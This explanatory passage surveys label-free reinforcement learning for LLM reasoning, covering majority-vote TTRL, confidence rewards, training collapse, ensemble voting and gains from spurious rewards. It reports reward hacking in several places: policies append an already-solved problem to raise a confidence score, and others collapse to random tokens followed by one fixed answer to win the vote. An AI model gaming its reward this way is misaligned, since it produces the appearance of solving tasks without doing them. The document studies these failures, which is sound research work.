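Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) trains a policy on test questions without using their answers. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, have the policy answer each question 64 times and treat the most common final answer, $\hat{a}$, as the label. The reward for attempt $i$, with final answer $a_i$, is

$$r_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_i = \hat{a} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

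GRPO then trains the policy on 32 of the attempts.

Suppose a policy produces two groups of ten answers to the fraction problem. In the first group, four answers are correct, 14, and the other six are wrong and all different. In the second, three answers are 14, five are the denominator, 35, and two are other wrong answers. The table shows the GRPO advantages when the label is the true answer and when it is the group's most common answer.

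| Group | Answer | Attempts | Advantage, true answer | Advantage, majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered errors | 14 | 4 | +1.22 | +1.22 |
| Scattered errors | Six different wrong answers | 6 | −0.82 | −0.82 |
| Shared error | 14 | 3 | +1.53 | −1 |
| Shared error | 35 | 5 | −0.65 | +1 |
| Shared error | Other wrong answers | 2 | −0.65 | −1 |

When errors are scattered, 40% accuracy is enough for the vote to give exactly the same update as the true answer. When samples share an error, the update makes the wrong answer, 35, more likely and the correct answer, 14, less likely. Drawing more samples makes the shared error more likely to win the vote. If the policy gives 14 with probability 30% and 35 with probability 50%, a vote over 64 samples picks 14 only about 3% of the time.

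Zuo and colleagues applied TTRL to each benchmark separately and tested the policy on the same questions. The table shows accuracy before and after training.

| Policy | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
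| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on MATH-500 almost as much as when the researchers trained it on the true answers to the test questions. Policies trained on one benchmark also improved on the others.

Some of the gain probably comes from learning to finish an answer properly. Before training, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36.3% of the medium-difficulty ones, which is strange if the scores reflect mathematical ability. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After training, its answers to those problems averaged 624 tokens, and 71.2% were correct.

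TTRL also worked on AIME 2024, where the majority label was right for only 37% of questions at the start. Zuo and colleagues explain this with what they call a "lucky hit". When the label is wrong, a wrong answer that differs from it still gets the correct reward of 0. Because the wrong answers were scattered, 92% of the individual rewards were right.

That figure is less reassuring than it seems, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved about 13% of these problems. Giving every attempt a reward of 0 would therefore be right about 87% of the time and teach the model nothing. When a question's label is wrong, every rewarded attempt is wrong too. In the terms used earlier, the false negative rate on that question is 1, so the gap $1-a-b$ is negative. Useful learning must therefore come mainly from the questions with correct labels and spread from there.

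Such spreading seems to happen. When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on AMC, its average accuracy after training was more than 20 points higher than its majority-vote accuracy before training. A policy that only learned to repeat its initial majority answers could not have done this.

### Rewarding confidence

Two attempts can reach the same answer with different degrees of confidence, so confidence gives a finer reward than a vote. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, introduced Intuitor, which uses a measure called self-certainty as the only reward:

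$$u(o|q) = -\frac{1}{|o|\,|\mathcal{V}|}\sum_{i=1}^{|o|}\sum_{j \in \mathcal{V}} \log\big(|\mathcal{V}|\; p_\theta(j \mid q, o_{<i})\big)$$

Here $q$ is the question, $o$ is the output, $|o|$ is its length in tokens and $\mathcal{V}$ is the vocabulary. The formula measures how far the policy's next-token distribution is from uniform at each position, then averages over the output.

Entropy measures the opposite, uncertainty about the next token:

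$$H_i = -\sum_{j \in \mathcal{V}} p_\theta(j \mid q, o_{<i}) \log p_\theta(j \mid q, o_{<i})$$

An entropy reward is higher when total or average entropy is lower. The two measures compare as follows for an imaginary vocabulary of four tokens.

| Next-token probabilities | Self-certainty | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 0 | 1.39 |
| 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 0.43 | 0.94 |
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 2.08 | 0.17 |

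Both measures would be the same if the most likely token were wrong, so these rewards can only help if the policy tends to be more confident when it is right.

Zhao, Kang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 problems from MATH and compared Intuitor with two other rewards. LiveCodeBench and CRUXEval-O test programming, which the training did not include.

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
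|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| True answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Majority answer | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

Training with self-certainty as the reward gave slightly worse results than training on the true answers in mathematics, but clearly better results in programming. The researchers suggest that rewarding self-certainty encourages the policy to explain its reasoning in ways that it can itself follow. The programming advantage was less consistent for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, which did better on LiveCodeBench but worse on CRUXEval-O than the policy trained on true answers.

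Whether a policy learns to exploit a confidence reward can depend on which copy of the model measures the confidence. When Zhao, Kang and colleagues used a frozen copy of the starting model, the policy learned within about 100 updates to append a problem it had already solved, and accuracy collapsed. The familiar text presumably raised the average confidence of the whole output. The policies in *ScalePRM* had learned to do the same. This did not happen in Zhao, Kang and colleagues' run with the current policy as the scorer.

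Research on entropy has produced conflicting results. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes work by Agarwal and colleagues that lowers entropy either directly, through fine-tuning, or by using it as a reward. *Entropy Regularization* (2026) reports that this work brought substantial gains in mathematics, physics and coding. But in a comparison by Zhao, Kang and colleagues, an entropy reward made training collapse.

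Large gains from entropy rewards can also be misleading. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports improvements across several model families, but notes that the Qwen2.5-Math models often scored at or near zero before training because they struggled to follow instructions.

*Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) proposes a related method that groups answers by meaning and rewards each answer with the probability of its group. The paper warns that a policy could learn to give confident wrong answers from the most common group.

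### Collapse under long training

A policy can earn the highest possible majority reward without doing any mathematics. If it answers "14" to every question, all its attempts agree and every one earns a reward of 1.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) observed a policy reaching a solution of this kind. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on majority labels from three sets of problems and tested it on three other benchmarks. With two of the training sets, its peak accuracy matched that of training on true answers. With DAPO, a set of about 17,000 competition problems, accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the final accuracy reached with true answers. It then collapsed, while the policy trained on true answers kept improving slowly.

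When accuracy fell, the majority reward jumped and the KL divergence rose sharply. The policy had begun to write essentially random tokens followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. A similar collapse occurred on MATH after more than two passes through the data.

Shafayat and colleagues recommend early stopping, but finding the peak means that the method still needs some true answers.

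A policy can also collapse to one answer on a single question without giving that answer to every question. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) analyses a mathematical model of training on one question, in which an answer's reward is the chance that another sample agrees with it. Exploration here means any term that keeps the policy's probability spread over many answers. If exploration is too weak, the policy almost always settles on whichever answer was most common at the start.

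Stronger exploration can keep the right answer among the samples, but if it treats all answers alike, it never changes their order, so 14 cannot overtake 35. The model leaves out what the policy learns from other questions, which is how TTRL improved on its initial votes.

Hwang and Hwang also examined a bonus for rare answers. In their model, adding the bonus before GRPO divides by the standard deviation prevents collapse if the bonus's coefficient is above $1/\log(G-1)$, where $G$ is the group size. For a group of 32 answers, the threshold is 0.29. Adding the bonus after the division requires a coefficient two to three times as large.

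When Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was trained with TTRL on MATH-500, adding the bonus before the division prevented collapse and raised the share of problems that the policy solved at least once in 32 attempts, but it lowered the accuracy of single attempts. The trainer thus has to choose between concentrating the policy on the answers it already gives most often and keeping alternatives that a better verifier might later identify as correct.

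### The self-confirming loop

Random reward errors and errors that follow the policy's own confidence should have different effects, as the section on bias explained. Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, measured the two separately. Their noise measure is the average difference between the reward used, $r_i$, and the true reward, $r_i^*$:

$$\rho_{\text{noise}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}|r_i - r_i^*|$$

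The majority reward has a noise of 0 in the group with scattered errors and 0.8 in the group with a shared error, because in the second group the three right answers and the five answers of 35 all get the wrong reward. A softer version gives each answer a reward equal to the share of samples that agree with it. If the two remaining wrong answers in the second group differ from each other, the soft reward lowers the noise there to 0.48, but it raises the noise in the first group to 0.30.

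Another measure, which the paper calls self-feedback bias, describes how closely the reward follows the policy's own judgement:

$$\rho_{\text{selfbias}} = 1 - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}|r_i - \tilde{r}_i|$$

Here $\tilde{r}_i$ is the reward that the policy would give based only on its own samples. With either the majority reward or the soft version, $r_i$ and $\tilde{r}_i$ are identical, so the measure has its maximum value of 1. This is harmful only when the majority is wrong.

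The last measure, which describes the direction of the errors, is the ratio of missing reward on right answers to undeserved reward on wrong ones, minus the ratio that random errors would produce. A negative value means too much undeserved reward. Suppose a policy always solves one question, but on another gives the right answer 5% of the time and a shared wrong answer 95% of the time. Random errors would produce a ratio of 1.11, since 52.5% of all the answers are right. The actual ratio is 0.05, so the measure is −1.05.

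To test each factor, Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 375,000 new arithmetic problems. They added noise to the true rewards, varying its amount, its direction (undeserved or missing rewards) and whether it depended on the policy's answers. More noise slowed learning, lowered the final accuracy and eventually caused collapse. For the same amount of noise, errors that depended on the policy's answers did substantially more harm than independent ones, and undeserved rewards did more harm than missing ones.

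They then ran ordinary majority-vote training and used the true answers to correct some of its reward errors.

| Errors corrected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57.6% |
| 10% of false positives | 66.6% |
| 30% of false positives | 75.4% |
| 50% of false positives | 83.1% |
| All false positives | 96.0% |
| All false negatives | 74.8% |

When the majority answer is wrong, removing every false positive gives all the answers in the group a reward of 0, so the policy learns nothing from that question. Correcting all the false positives is therefore equivalent to skipping the questions on which the vote is wrong. On this dataset, a trainer who knew which votes were wrong would need no other information about the answers.

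Several methods try to identify majority votes that chose a wrong answer, without knowing the right one. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer as the label only if the agreement meets strict criteria, and it labels some answers as wrong. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses outside tools to check popular answers. Strict criteria can catch a weak majority but not a mistake that nearly all the answers share, while an outside tool can catch both if it suits the problem.

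### Asking several policies

Tan and colleagues' remedy, called RLER, trains two or more policies and averages their votes. If one policy favours 35 by 50% to 30%, and another favours 14 by 45% to 20%, the averages are 37.5% for 14 and 35% for 35, so the right answer wins. The reward for answer $i$ is

$$r_i = (1-\alpha)\,\bar{p}_i + \alpha\, h_i$$

where $\bar{p}_i$ is the answer's average share of the votes, $h_i$ is 1 for the winning answer and 0 for the others, and $\alpha$ is the ensemble's confidence in the winner. A confident ensemble gives nearly all the reward to the winner, while a divided one also gives some to the runners-up. RLER uses fewer of the winning answers for training when confidence is low. At the end, it merges the policies into one.

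The next table compares this remedy with other rewards. The competition columns show averages over six mathematics benchmarks for Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on DAPO, and the arithmetic columns show results for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. "Any" is the share of problems that the policy solved at least once in 8 attempts for competition problems and in 16 for arithmetic.

| Reward | Competition, average | Competition, any | Arithmetic, average | Arithmetic, any |
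|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.7% | 54.8% | 41.5% | 89.2% |
| Majority answer | 33.0% | 47.1% | 57.4% | 60.2% |
| Self-certainty | 33.7% | 48.3% | 60.4% | 61.5% |
| RLER | 37.5% | 52.8% | 71.5% | 75.8% |
| True answers | 38.9% | 55.5% | 93.2% | 95.5% |

The paper's abstract reports that RLER came within 3.6% of training with true answers, which is the relative difference between their scores on the competition problems (37.5 and 38.9). On arithmetic, RLER scored almost 22 percentage points lower. It obtained about 89% of the improvement that true answers gave on the competition problems, but only 58% on arithmetic.

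All three self-generated rewards also reduced the share of problems that the policy could solve at least once. On arithmetic, majority voting raised average accuracy by 16 points, but the policy could no longer find the right answer to nearly 30% of the problems. Training with true answers improved both measures.

RLER's policies all start from the same model, so they may share its mistakes. Training them on different questions made them more varied at first, and the combined vote's advantage over the average policy rose from 0.5 to 4.9 percentage points, but this advantage had fallen to 2.1 points by the end of training. The filter for bad votes is also fairly weak. RLER used 12.0 of every 16 answers when the vote was right and 11.3 when it was wrong.

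Majority voting and RLER helped outside mathematics too. Training on a broad set of questions raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on the multi-subject test MMLU-Pro from 48.7% to 54.1% with the majority reward and to 55.1% with RLER. The score reached 56.4% when a language model instead compared the policy's answers with reference answers during training.

### Rewarding reasoning that makes the reference answer likely

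If a reference answer is available but hard to match, the trainer can ask how probable the policy finds it after writing out its reasoning. Let $z$ be the reasoning and $y^*$ the reference answer. The policy's overall chance of giving the reference answer to question $x$ is

$$P_\theta(y^* \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\big[\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)\big]$$

The quantity inside the brackets can serve as the reward for the reasoning:

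$$r(z) = \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)$$

Answer matching and the probability reward have the same average when there is only one acceptable way to write the answer, but the probability reward has less random variation. If a chain of reasoning leads to $y^*$ 90% of the time, answer matching gives it a reward of 1 in those cases and 0 in the rest, while the probability reward gives it 0.9 every time. If half of the policy's reasoning leads to $y^*$ with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.1, the variance is 0.25 with answer matching and 0.16 with the probability reward.

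The gradient, which gives the direction of the update, has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta P_\theta(y^*|x) = \mathbb{E}_z\Big[r(z)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z|x) + r(z)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^*|x,z)\Big]$$

The first part makes useful reasoning more likely. The second trains the policy to give the reference answer after that reasoning, with more weight on reasoning that already led to that answer. With enough repetition, the second part could also lead the policy to memorise the answer, after which even poor reasoning would earn a high reward.

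Like answer matching, this reward overlooks the sign errors in solution B, and a wrong reference answer would mislead it.

Answers in law, medicine or history are often whole sentences, which can be worded in more than one way. If the reference is "within thirty days", a policy that would write "no later than a month" gives the exact phrase a low probability. Longer references also tend to have lower total probabilities. A reference of 50 tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, has a total probability of only 8%.

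Averaging the token probabilities avoids the problem of length but gives style too much influence. Suppose good reasoning gives each of the reference answer's 50 tokens a probability of 0.9. Other reasoning reaches the opposite conclusion and lowers the probability of the word "not" to 0.1. But because its style resembles the reference, it raises the probability of the other 49 tokens to 0.92. Its average is 0.904, so the wrong reasoning gets the higher reward. GRPO would then turn this tiny difference into a full-sized update.

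### Gains from random rewards

An improvement during training does not prove that the reward contained useful information. The best-known demonstration is the 2025 paper *Spurious Rewards*. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, while true rewards raised it by 29.1. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) notes that rewards for format alone, or for wrong answers, also produced gains. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the Qwen model's gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025.

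This is surprising because a random reward gives every answer an average advantage of zero. One possible explanation is GRPO's clipping rule. If the rule stops raising a token's probability after a 20% increase, a token with a probability of 2% can rise only to 2.4% in one round of updates. A token at 85% never reaches its limit, because a 20% increase would take it past 100%. Random updates may therefore strengthen what the policy already does most. For Qwen2.5-Math, that includes reasoning in the style of computer code, which seems to help it.

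Others suspect contamination, meaning the model saw the test questions in its earlier training. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest of the problem in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark without this contamination, only correct rewards produced stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* proposes that random rewards lead the model to retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

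*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) replies that researchers have found contamination only in test sets such as MATH-500. It considers its own training data clean because that data is not among the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math. This addresses the concern about the training questions but not the one about the test, because a policy could train on entirely new questions and still become better at recalling answers to test questions it had already seen.

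Another objection is that the bias from clipping is too small to explain the gains, which also appear in some models outside the Qwen family. The review concludes that the question is still open because the experiments used different models, prompts and clipping settings.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gives a broader explanation, based on OLMo-2. It attributes the gains to some random updates reinforcing useful behaviour that the starting model can already produce from the prompt. Including an instruction to solve a mathematics problem made a difference even when random tokens replaced the questions. Contamination and a preference for code could both be special cases of this explanation.

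The dispute affects how much weight to give TTRL's most striking results. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 36.7 points on MATH-500 with majority rewards, but it also gained 21.4 with random ones. The two gains come from experiments with different settings, so the difference between them does not measure the effect of majority voting. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's gain of 15.1 points is smaller but more convincing, because random rewards did little for Llama models.

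Tan and colleagues' arithmetic problems provide a cleaner test because the researchers generated them for the experiment. Random rewards did not improve Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on these problems and sometimes made it worse. Majority rewards raised the same model's accuracy from 41.5% to 57.4%, while rewards based on the true answers raised it to 93.2%. The votes therefore carried information about the answers, though far less than the true answers did.
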